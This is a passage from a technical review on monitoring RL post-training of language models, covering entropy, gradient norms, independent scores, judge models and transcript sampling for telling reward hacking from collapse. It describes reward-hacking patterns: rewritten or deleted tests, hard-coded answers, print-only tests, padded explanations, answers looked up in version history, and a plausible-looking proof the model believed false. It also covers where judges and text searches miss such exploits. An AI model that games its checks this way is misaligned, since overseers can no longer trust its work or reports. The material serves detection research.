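Rising entropy has several possible causes too. A rare behaviour may be becoming more common, or the KL penalty may be pulling the policy back toward a more varied reference model. Corrupted updates can also spread probability over tokens that make no sense in context. In the LongCat runs, entropy rose together with the number of responses with an extreme disagreement between trainer and engine. But incoherent text doesn't always have high entropy, since a model stuck repeating one phrase puts nearly all its probability on a single next token.

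### Convergence and collapse

Entropy collapse occurs when a policy narrows so early that it stops finding better answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two preliminary runs that gave a term rewarding entropy a weight of 0.001 or 0.005. The larger weight did more to prevent the collapse and gave better test results.

*Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that make 75 or more tool calls per task. To distinguish collapse from convergence, its software detects a collapse only if entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped rising. It then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus.

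An exploit that has spread to nearly every response can meet both conditions, because its reward flattens at the top of the scale. The rollback would then remove the exploit temporarily but leave the loophole open. Before using such a trigger, an engineer should check whether the reward flattened at a level that legitimate responses could plausibly reach.

Reading the responses sometimes identifies a collapse more clearly than any curve. In the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run of Yu, Li and Wu, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Responses began to run up to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every response failed, most groups had no spread in reward, so training did little to help the model recover.

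### What enters the gradient norm

For a loss averaged over tokens, and leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient is

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\,A_i\,J_{i,t}^{\top}\big(e_{i,t}-\pi_{i,t}\big)$$

- $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch.
- $w_{i,t}$ is the token's ratio weight, which is zero if clipping has removed its gradient.
- $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$.
- $\pi_{i,t}$ is the list of next-token probabilities, and $e_{i,t}$ is a list of the same length with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others.
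- $J_{i,t}$ holds the sensitivity of each logit to each weight.

With scores of 0 or 1, the largest possible advantage is that of a lone success, which is 5.57 in a group of 32. When successes are rare, the gradient norm may jump at steps where one appears, whether it is legitimate or a reward exploit.

The difference in brackets depends on how surprising the token was. With two possible tokens at 0.99 and 0.01, its length is 0.014 if the model samples the likely one and 1.40 if it samples the other. It can never exceed $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. When the trainer's own policy supplies the samples, entropy also limits the average:

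$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e-\pi\rVert^2=1-\sum_v\pi(v)^2\le H$$

A low-entropy policy mostly samples tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its gradients should be small. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a similar result, that entropy bounds the norm of the policy gradient in training without entropy control. This bound fails if a separate engine generates the samples, because that engine may often sample tokens to which the trainer assigns very low probability. Each of these tokens adds a large term to the gradient, even when the trainer's entropy is low.

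Ratio weights have no limit unless the software caps them. Small gaps can add up over a whole response and push its weight into the thousands. If the software calculates the ratio in FP16, a log-ratio above about 11.1 produces infinity, because the largest number in that format is 65,504. Longer responses also contribute more to the gradient if the software adds up the token gradients without dividing by length. Quadrupling the length multiplies a response's contribution by between 2 (if the token gradients point in unrelated directions) and 4 (if they all point the same way).

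An exploit changes the gradient mainly through the advantages and the surprisal of the sampled tokens, both of which have limits. An exploit could therefore explain a moderate rise in the gradient norm. If the norm rises to many thousands of times its usual level, the ratio weights, the logit sensitivities or the arithmetic are more likely causes. Logging the largest weight, the largest advantage and the share of very improbable tokens would help narrow down the cause.

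The formulas suggest the following patterns, although nobody has measured how often each one occurs:

| Situation | Entropy | Gradient norm before capping |
|---|---|---|
| A skill or an exploit is spreading | Usually falls, but can rise while a rare behaviour gains ground | Moderate, with jumps from rare successes |
| A skill or an exploit appears in nearly every response | Low if the responses share a template | Reward-driven part fades |
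| The policy has narrowed too early | Low, while the reward is flat | Usually small |
| Mismatch or oversized steps corrupt the updates | Can move either way | Often rises, sometimes by orders of magnitude |
| Nearly every response is incoherent and fails | High for random text, low for repetition | Reward-driven part fades |

A gradient norm that is infinite or NaN always means that the arithmetic has failed, but an exploit can cause the failure if it gives every response in a group the same score and the code doesn't guard against division by zero.

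### The norm before and after capping

Most trainers cap the gradient norm, commonly at 1, by scaling down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds the cap. If the log records the norm after capping, a jump to 1,000 appears as 1, and an explosion looks like a flat line. PyTorch's standard capping function returns the norm before capping, which is more useful.

Capping the gradient norm limits the length of the step but keeps its direction. If a few corrupted tokens produce almost all of a gradient with norm 1,000, they still determine almost all of the step after the norm is capped at 1, and the other tokens' contribution shrinks a thousandfold.

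Without a cap on the gradient norm, a spike can disturb the run long after the norm has returned to normal. The Adam optimizer divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. With typical settings, this average keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step. After a single gradient 1,000 times the usual size, later steps are about 32 times too small, and the denominator takes about 1,400 steps to halve. The reward may then stall while the logged norm looks normal, so when a run stalls, it is worth checking the log for an earlier spike.

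### Runs in which the norm exploded

*When Speed Kills Stability*, by Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), describes four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools over several turns. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 responses each and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Some runs were on-policy, with one update on all 1,024 responses, and the others split the responses into batches of 256 and made one update per batch. In every run, the gradient norm exploded after a period of stable learning and the model collapsed.

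The on-policy failures show that such a collapse can happen without repeated updates on one batch. Liu and colleagues tried the usual remedies without success, then turned to the mismatch between trainer and engine. The gradient norms alone could not have identified the mismatch as the cause. The VeXact comparison is stronger evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse. Liu and colleagues have since revised their post, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and interpretations of its charts.

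An exploding norm doesn't always accompany a falling reward. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Hidden tests check the result. The full recipe used 90 tasks, 32 attempts per task, one update per batch and a small KL penalty. They then retrained the model six times, changing one component each time. These are the readings at step 90, the last step:

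| Variant | Entropy | Gradient norm | Clip fraction | Training reward | Test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.217 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.997 | 79.5 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 0.194 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.999 | 77.7 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 0.140 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.994 | 74.1 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 0.093 | 0.037 | 0 | 0.993 | 73.5 |
| No KL penalty | 0.038 | 47,000 | 0 | 0.984 | 72.5 |
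| Groups of 8 | 0.156 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.931 | 63.1 |
| Two updates per batch | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.0009 | 0.946 | 62.1 |

The run without a KL penalty had a gradient norm more than 700,000 times the next highest. Its training reward was still 0.984, and its clip fraction was zero because it made only one update per batch, so an engineer watching only those two metrics would have seen nothing wrong.

The rewards cannot account for a norm of 47,000. The update ratio is 1, the advantage is at most 5.57 and the surprise term is at most 1.41, so their product is less than 8 per token. The remaining factor of about 6,000 must come from the sensitivity of the logits to the weights or from an error in the calculation, and we can't tell which from the table.

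Two runs ended with almost the same entropy, 0.038 and 0.036, but one had an exploded gradient norm and the other a norm of 0.064. The run with the exploded norm had the better test score, 72.5% against 62.1%. In these runs, low entropy therefore did not predict the size of the gradient, which in turn did not predict the score.

Pu and colleagues note that ranking the variants by final entropy gives almost the same order as ranking them by test score. The exception is the run with groups of 8, which had the third-highest entropy but the second-lowest score. It also trained on a quarter as many responses. Each variant had only one run, so the differences may partly reflect chance. The reported error of about 0.5 points comes from repeated tests of the same checkpoint, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

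The gap between training reward and test score isn't evidence of an exploit either, because the full recipe had a gap too, and a model trained on 90 tasks for 90 steps can be expected to do better on them than on new ones.

### Whether the curves give early warning

An early warning sign must appear before the damage and rarely appear in healthy runs. A sharp early fall in entropy fails the second requirement, since Cui and colleagues saw one in all eleven models they tested. Suppose 10% of runs collapse, and an alarm sounds in 90% of those and 30% of the others. Only one alarm in four would then precede a collapse, so a published warning time means little without the number of false alarms.

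The published curves also show little lead time between a change in entropy and a plateau in score, although entropy helps to explain the plateaus. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), the GRPO run had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and its test score stopped improving at around the same step. With an ordinary entropy bonus, entropy fluctuated drastically from then on, and the score also levelled off. Only the run using the paper's own method, which kept entropy stable, continued to improve. In the AppWorld experiment, the runs with and without the KL penalty learned almost identically for the first half. After about step 70, entropy collapsed in the run without the penalty and its score on development tasks stalled.

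*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few GPUs, organized around what went wrong. If entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma advises checking the spread of rewards and the length of responses as well as entropy. When the reward rises and evaluation scores fall, he first checks the separate components of the reward and the model's behaviour. In one of his runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. One person's experience can suggest where to look first, but we can't tell from it how often the same signs would be false alarms on other systems.

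## Can a second, independent score separate an exploit from a collapse?

Log-probabilities, entropy and gradient norms describe the policy regardless of whether its responses do the task. An independent score measures task success more directly. It rates the same outputs, or outputs on held-out tasks, and the optimizer never trains on it. Engineers commonly use a benchmark with known answers, a stronger judge model or a sample of human ratings. They compute the score at successive checkpoints and check whether it moves in the same direction as the training reward.

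### What each combination of directions means

| Training reward | Independent score | Likeliest explanation | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Exploit | Overfitting to the training tasks, noise |
| Up | Up | Learning | An exploit that also fools the second score |
| Down | Down | Collapse | A fault in machinery that both scores use |
| Down | Up | The grader penalizes good responses | Harder training prompts, noise |
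| Up | Flat | Exploit or overfitting | The second score is at its ceiling |
| Down | Flat | Grader fault, such as timeouts | Harder training prompts |
| Flat | Up | Progress that the grader can't register | Noise |
| Flat | Down | A saturated exploit that keeps eroding quality | Drift after the learning signal has gone |
| Flat | Flat | No learning signal | Steps that are too small |

The first and third rows separate the two main causes because there is no particular reason for a corrupted update to improve one score and damage the other. In the mixture-of-experts run with vLLM in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, training reward and validation reward both fell. An exploit, by contrast, needs an optimizer that still works well enough to raise the reward. CHERRL's onset criterion applies the same idea by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.

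### Runs in which the true score is known

Most independent scores are approximations, which makes it hard to check the test itself. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem with a task whose true score a program can compute. The model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request and names the features that decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against different graders. Its true score on held-out policies was 0.731 before training.

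| What the grader checked | Grader's final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the decisive features | Same as the true score | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the decisive features are among those named | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only the word "allow" or "block" | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Neither of the two middle graders penalizes extra features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. One response from late in training named eight features when only three determined the outcome. The directional test correctly classifies this as an exploit, since the reward rose while the true score fell.

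With the last grader, the model already gave the right decision word, so the reward reached its maximum almost at once and 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. The true score hardly moved, while runs with the exact grader ended 0.157 higher on average. Comparing the true score with its starting value would miss this loss, so an engineer needs a control run with a better grader to see it.

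With the grader in the second row, the policy's true score fell in all ten replication runs across different models and software, though the size of the drop was less consistent. The drop exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs.

### Counting exploits prompt by prompt

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) applied the directional test to individual prompts. The policies were small, about the size of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model), and a learned reward model supplied the training reward. Two judge models, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana compared replies to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, giving 1,920 prompt-level transitions.

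A transition counts as reward hacking if the reward rose and the first judge's score fell. The share was highest in "aggressive" PPO, which had no KL penalty: 37 of 256 transitions, or 14.45%. The four combinations of directions in that setting were:

| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Reward fell | 30 | 27 |

In the other 136 transitions, at least one of the two scores stayed the same.

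The tolerance is 0.00000001, so practically any change counts. A reward model's output changes with almost any rewording, and it will rise about half the time even if the policy isn't improving. If both scores were moving at random, we would expect each of the four combinations about 30 times. A chi-square test, which measures how far the observed counts differ from the expected ones, gives 2.47 on 3 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large nearly half the time.

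This calculation is ours, not Abahana's. It assumes the transitions are independent, which is not entirely true because successive transitions on a prompt share a checkpoint. Still, the 14.45% can't be read as the rate at which the policy exploited its reward model. Some of the 37 transitions may be real exploits, but the counts don't show more such transitions than noise would produce.

An optimizer pushes the reward up, so if exploits were common, transitions with a rising reward and a falling judge score should clearly outnumber those with a falling reward and a rising judge score. Across all settings, there were 127 such transitions and 122 of the reverse.

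Abahana's other results also point to noise:

- **Larger tolerances.** When a change had to reach 0.2 to count, the 127 exploit transitions fell to 86. Among transitions between checkpoint averages, the number fell from 4 to zero.
- **Disagreement between judges.** The two judges' average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions. That is 45%, close to the 50% that two coin flips would give.
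- **Reference models.** In the settings without PPO, both scores usually stayed exactly the same, but in 94 of 512 transitions only one of them changed. A likely explanation is that the judge gave the same text a different score the second time. Abahana took one judge score per reply, so the data can't confirm this.

Individual replies can be more persuasive than the counts. When asked about tax software, one policy first named real products and later recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. But the reward model may have failed to detect the invented names. To call this an exploit, we would need such names to become more frequent as training continued.

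### How much an alarm is worth

Abahana also trained a classifier to predict which transitions would count as reward hacking, using only measurements from before each transition. Its AUC was 0.821, so it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen exploit transition than to a randomly chosen other transition about 82% of the time.

Most of its alarms were nevertheless false. The published rates imply roughly these counts for the test set:

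| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as reward hacking | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Other transitions | 150 | 388 | 538 |

The classifier caught 30 of 38 exploit transitions, a recall of 0.789. But five of every six of its 180 alarms were false, a precision of 0.167. Although it flagged only 28% of the harmless transitions, these outnumbered exploits 14 to 1.

An alarm was 2.8 times as likely before an exploit transition as before any other transition (the likelihood ratio), so an alarm raises the probability of an exploit from 6.6% to 16.7%. If 30% of transitions were exploits, about 55% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. At the actual rate of 6.6%, the classifier would have to reduce false alarms from 28% to under 6% of harmless transitions for half its alarms to be correct.

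The absence of an alarm was more informative in absolute terms, since only 8 of 396 unflagged transitions (2%) were exploits. Abahana therefore recommends using the classifier to choose what to review first, not to certify a run.

These figures may also overstate the classifier's performance, because the labels it predicts are noisy. Its strongest predictor was a high earlier judge score, and a low earlier reward also raised the predicted risk. An unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low reward by a higher one, even if the policy hasn't changed. A rising reward with a falling judge score is the pattern that counts as reward hacking. Abahana also split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and runs appear in both training and test data.

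### When the held-out reward rises more slowly

Some runs have no second grader, and engineers watch the same reward on held-out tasks instead. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, turn this comparison into a single number, the coupling ratio. They fit a plateau $R_\infty$ to each reward curve and measure how fast the curve closes the remaining distance:

$$\lambda=\text{slope of }-\log\big(R_\infty-R(t)\big),\qquad \text{coupling ratio}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{held-out}}}{|\lambda_{\text{train}}|}$$

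Suppose both plateaus are 0.80. Over 100 steps, the training reward rises from 0.50 to 0.65, which halves its distance to the plateau, while the held-out reward rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The distances shrink at exponential rates of 0.0069 and 0.0022 per step, so the ratio of the held-out rate to the training rate is 0.32. Ghosh and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as healthy and a ratio falling toward 0 as reward hacking.

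Ghosh and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, using groups of 4 and 16 responses. With groups of 4, the ratio for two of the models, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, stayed below 1 throughout training. They call this the hacking signature.

Ordinary overfitting would also lower the ratio. The grader compares the final answer with the known one on both sets of problems, so a model that memorizes training answers would gain more on the training problems without exploiting any loophole. An exploit that works equally well on new problems would leave the ratio at 1.

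The transfer results make an exploit less likely in one of the flagged runs. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat's single-attempt accuracy on GSM-Plus, another set of school mathematics problems, rose from 25.6% to 40.3% with groups of 4, but reached only 30.8% with groups of 16. A policy that had only learned to exploit the GSM8K grader would be unlikely to improve this much on a different test set, although GSM-Plus resembles the training problems.

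The ratio also ignores how much the rewards rise, because each curve has its own fitted plateau. If the training reward gains 0.40 and the held-out reward gains 0.04 over the same period and with the same curve shape, the ratio is 1. The ratio becomes unreliable when the training reward levels off, because the denominator approaches zero. The small-group runs had an evaluation only every 100 steps, so most of their held-out curves had too few points for a good fit.

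An engineer can separate overfitting from an exploit by changing the tasks and the grader one at a time:

| | Original grader | Trusted second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Rises in both cases | Rises with overfitting, stays flat or falls with an exploit |
| New tasks | Lags with overfitting, usually rises with an exploit that transfers | Lags in both cases |

The top right cell is the most useful because it holds the tasks constant, so a gap there can't come from a failure to generalize.

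### Failures that training created

An independent judge may find many bad responses after training that the model would have given without it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to isolate the failures that reinforcement learning had caused. They trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward favored refusal because it deducted 1.5 points for an unnecessary refusal and 3 for answering a risky question. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results.

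They report two rates:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of all responses after reinforcement learning that the judge classifies as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among responses that earned more training reward than the response of the starting model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning.

The hacking rate was 42.6% with the simplest reward and the smallest model. The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate in several settings. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively created failures.

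The comparison shows that gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses. But the second rate also counts prompts on which the starting model's response was already bad. Suppose 40 of 100 responses earn more reward than before and the judge rejects 20 of them, a rate of 50%. If the starting model had already failed on 15 of those 20 prompts, only five of the failures are new. A direct measure would count the prompts on which a good response became bad and subtract those on which a bad one became good.

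The paper's pairwise comparison comes closer to this. The judge saw both responses to a prompt and scored each from 0 to 10. With the simplest reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's responses scored 0.98 points lower on average than before reinforcement learning. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of responses were judged worse. This is better evidence that training did harm, although it comes from a single judge.

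Two rising scores don't guarantee healthy learning. In a separate experiment with questions about charts, the training reward depended only on the format of the response. The reward grew by a factor of 4.7, while accuracy grew by a factor of only 1.1. This would count as learning under the directional test, so the size of the two gains matters as well as their direction.

### When the second score shares the flaw

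A second score can't expose an exploit that inflates both scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how this can happen or be avoided in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using a language model to check each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. A panel of three stronger models from different developers checked the same responses against the same rubric.

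Every 25 steps, researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The rise is better evidence of an exploit than the level, since an inaccurate grader credits some criteria by mistake from the start.

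Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark outside the training setup, supported the panel's findings. The model trained with the weaker grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end.

But the panel used the same rubric as the training grader, so it missed problems the rubric didn't cover. Even with a stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who rated overall quality without it preferred the original. The trained model covered more of the listed points but had become less accurate, concise and relevant. An engineer who relied on the panel would have seen both the training score and the panel's score rise, and would have missed this decline.

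Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the software then calculates how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. Within each run, this gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The measure still depends on the rubric, so it can't be expected to reveal what the rubric leaves out.

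Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes its nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, so even a unanimous verdict can be mistaken. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A judge from a different developer therefore gives a better second score, but a strong judge may still share a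 strong grader's mistakes.

Held-out tasks have the same weakness if they contain the loophole. In Countdown-Code, anyone who ran only the tests that the cheating models returned would have seen an excellent pass rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which it is impossible to tell correct responses from hacked ones using only the information available during training. Under those conditions, the second score has to use information from outside the training setup.

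### Noise and averages

A small evaluation often gets the direction of a change wrong. If a model solves 60% of 100 problems, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent evaluations is 6.9 points. A 3-point fall is therefore weak evidence of a real change. Each evaluation would need about 2,100 problems for a 3-point fall to equal two standard errors. Using the same problems at both checkpoints usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel.

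If the training reward is rising and the independent score is truly constant, noise will make the score appear to fall at about half of the checkpoints. A rule that uses only the signs of the two changes would report an exploit each time. Engineers can avoid many of these false alarms by setting a minimum change in advance and requiring it to persist over several checkpoints.

Averaging scores reduces noise but can hide a group of prompts that got worse. Yao and colleagues trained models with an improved reward that also compared responses with reference answers. The 2-billion-parameter model's average score rose by 0.21 points, yet 40.0% of its responses scored lower than before. The 32-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.22 points, and 26.4% of its responses scored lower. Some of these declines may be judging noise. Comparing the scores of two sets of responses from the starting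 model would show how many declines to expect without training.

Abahana found settings in which the checkpoint averages showed no exploit but individual prompts did, and reports that 38 of the 64 prompts had two or more exploit transitions. We would expect about the same number if the 127 transitions had fallen on the prompts at random, so the count does not show that exploits concentrate on vulnerable prompts. This calculation is also ours, and it treats the transitions as independent. The average prompt had two exploit transitions out of 30, and the worst had five, which is also within the range of chance. A prompt with 15 would be well outside that range, and an engineer should read its responses first.

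## How many transcripts must be read, and what should the reader look for?

An independent score can show that the reward no longer tracks quality, but someone has to read the responses to learn how the policy gets that reward. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 responses per step produces about a million transcripts. An engineer can read a few hundred at most, so the choice of sample matters a lot.

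### How large a random sample has to be

If a share $p$ of the responses contain an exploit, a random sample of $n$ includes at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If 10% of transcripts contain an exploit, a reader needs to read 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a rate of 1% they need 299, and at 0.1% they need 2,995. A reader who finds nothing in 299 transcripts can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for exploits they would have recognized. If they recognize only half of the exploits they see, a 1% rate is effectively 0.5%, and they need 598 transcripts.

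The formula assumes that the transcripts are independent, but responses to the same prompt are correlated. Suppose an exploit works on 1% of prompts and every response to those prompts uses it. Reading all eight responses to each of 37 prompts, or 296 transcripts, gives only a 31% chance of seeing the exploit. Reading one response to each of 299 prompts raises the chance to 95%.

Finding one exploit doesn't show that training is reinforcing the behaviour, so the reader also needs a sample from an earlier checkpoint. For example, a reader might find no exploits in 50 early transcripts and six in 50 late ones. If the behaviour were equally common at both checkpoints, there would be only about a 1.3% chance that all six would be in the late sample.

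### Which transcripts to read first

Exploits raise reward most on prompts that the model can't otherwise solve, so passing responses to newly solved prompts are a good place to start. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are exploits, a rate of 1%. If 400 of the responses are passes on newly solved prompts and 80 of those are exploits, the rate in this group is 20%, and reading 14 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing an exploit. At five minutes per transcript, that takes a little over an hour. A random sample from the full set would need 299 transcripts for the same chance, which would take about 25 hours.

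A prompt counts as "newly solved" here if every attempt failed at an earlier checkpoint and at least one passes now. With eight attempts per prompt, this group will include some prompts that the model could already solve occasionally. A prompt with a true success rate of 10% fails all eight attempts 43% of the time.

The responses with the highest advantages are worth reading because training reinforces them most strongly. They stop being useful once nearly every response uses the exploit and the advantages have vanished, but by then a reader will quickly find the exploit in a random sample.

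Neither group is likely to contain much numerical damage, because damaged responses usually fail. To find it, the reader can look at the responses with the largest log-probability gaps, starting at the token where the gap occurs. Large gaps also occur in harmless text when the model is unsure of the next token, so the reader needs random transcripts for comparison.

| Transcripts | Number | What they are for | What they miss |
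|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on newly solved prompts | 30 | Exploits that replace a missing skill | Exploits on prompts that the model could already solve |
| Highest advantages | 30 | Behaviour that the update reinforces most | Exploits that nearly every response uses |
| Largest log-probability gaps | 30 | Damage from training-inference mismatch | Damage from oversized steps |
| Random, current checkpoint | 60 | Failures and ordinary behaviour | Behaviour in fewer than about 5% of responses |
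| Random, early checkpoint | 60 | What was already there before the reward changed | The same |

Reading 30 transcripts from a group gives a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 10% of them, and reading 60 gives the same chance for one that occurs in 5%. How to split the reading between groups is a judgment call and has not been tested on real runs. The rate in a selected group is a poor guide to the rate in the whole run, which has to be estimated from the random samples.

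Software can help choose which transcripts to read. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agent transcripts. A language model summarizes each action, leaving out the details of the task, and the tool places similar summaries near each other on a map. It then highlights the regions where one group has more actions than the others. On three sets of benchmark transcripts, a person reading actions in random order would have reached the first confirmed exploit after an average of 6, 91 and 29 actions. In the tool's suggested order, they would have needed to read 1, 4 and 3.

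Those tests compared different models or different versions of a task. In a training run, the obvious groups to compare are an early and a late checkpoint. A newly learned skill would stand out on such a map just as an exploit would, and a very rare exploit might not form a visible cluster.

### What exploits look like

Exploits tend to be coherent because the policy has to produce something that the grader accepts. They also tend to recur across unrelated prompts, as hard-coded answers did in the runs of Deng and colleagues. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues list typical patterns, from flattery and needless length to fabricated reasoning and rewritten tests. What to look for depends on the task:

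- **Programs.** Common signs are special cases for the tested inputs, changed or deleted tests, and code that the program never calls. When Zhong and colleagues examined GPT-5's attempts at deliberately unsolvable programming tasks, they found altered test assertions, special-case logic and internal variables that existed only to satisfy the tests.
- **Written answers.** The reader should look for the same phrase, compliment or layout in answers to unrelated questions.
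- **Agents with tools.** The agent may look up the answer. In the Commit0 benchmark, models had to rewrite code that the benchmark's designers had removed, but the original was still in the version history. After the maintainers deleted that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

An exploit can change form during a run. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters write access to the function that tested their programs. In the first ten steps or so, many responses rewrote the tests but kept assertions that their own solutions failed, so they earned little reward. Rewriting then became less common, and when it returned after about step 25, the new tests contained only print statements, which can't fail. A reader would have missed the early attempts by reading only passing responses, and the version that took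 over by searching for rewritten assertions.

The hardest exploits to recognize are wrong answers that look right. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, a forum thread about AI and theorem proving, quotes an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4. The model concluded in its private reasoning that the theorem it had to prove could not be true, but still gave a "superficially reasonable solution". A reader who saw only the final answer would have had to check the proof to find the problem. Readers of transcripts about mathematics or programs therefore have to check some of the work, which makes each transcript slower to review.

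### What numerical damage looks like

People usually expect numerical damage to produce broken syntax, mixed languages or endless repetition. This expectation fits the LongCat team's account of single tokens that spoil a response, and corrupted updates could have a similar effect.

There is little documented evidence because papers on mismatch experiments mostly show curves. The best-described textual collapse so far is the Clip-Cov run of Yu, Li and Wu, but nobody has shown that a numerical fault caused it.

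The same signs also appear in runs that produce a working model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists behaviours that Anthropic's researchers saw at least a few times during training, including looping output after the model had finished a task and non-English characters in the middle of code. It doesn't give a cause. A handful of such transcripts among hundreds of thousands is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and an engineer should look for an increase in their frequency since the early checkpoint.

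Text can also stay fluent despite numerical damage. In the competition problem where the trainer and engine diverged after "The problem states", both continuations were good English. In the collapsed stale-engine runs of Li and colleagues, the model gave very short answers rather than endless ones.

Incoherent text can be an exploit if it earns reward, as when a grader counts crashed tests as passes, so the reader should compare the text with its score. Garbled responses that score well suggest a flaw in the grader. If they fail, damaged updates or a policy that has narrowed too far would be more consistent with the result.

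The reader can also check the log-probability gap at the token where each response first goes wrong. Suppose 1% of all tokens have a gap above some threshold, but 12 of 30 responses first go wrong at such a token, far more than chance would produce. Unlikely tokens tend to have larger gaps anyway, so the fair comparison is with equally improbable tokens in responses that stayed coherent. This test follows from the mechanism, but it still needs to be tried on runs with a known fault.

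### Programs as readers

Once a person has found an exploit, a short program can count the stored responses that contain it. Plotting that count over training steps shows whether the behaviour is spreading. For programming tasks, running the code is often better than searching its text. The engineer can restore the original tests, try new inputs to expose hard-coded answers, or trace which functions the program calls.

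Such checks take little effort to run and are consistent, but they can only find kinds of exploit that somebody already knows to look for. A text search can miss even a familiar exploit if its form changes slightly.

### Language models as judges

A language-model judge can read far more transcripts than a person and can flag behavior that no rule describes, but it may miss an exploit that looks like ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge an agent that used the version history to find the correct fix for a software bug. The judge described this as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. Adding examples found with their tool to the judge's instructions improved weaker judges' AUC by up to 6.5 percentage points.

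A judge's false alarms make low rates hard to measure. If it flags a share $f$ of all responses, catches a share $s$ of the exploits and wrongly flags a share $u$ of the others, the true exploit rate is

$$p=\frac{f-u}{s-u}$$

With $s=80\%$ and $u=5\%$, a judge that flags 6% of responses implies an exploit rate of 1.3%. If it flags 5%, the estimate is zero. To use the formula, a person has to label a sample for the judge to classify and repeat this during the run, because the judge's error rates can change as the policy's writing changes.

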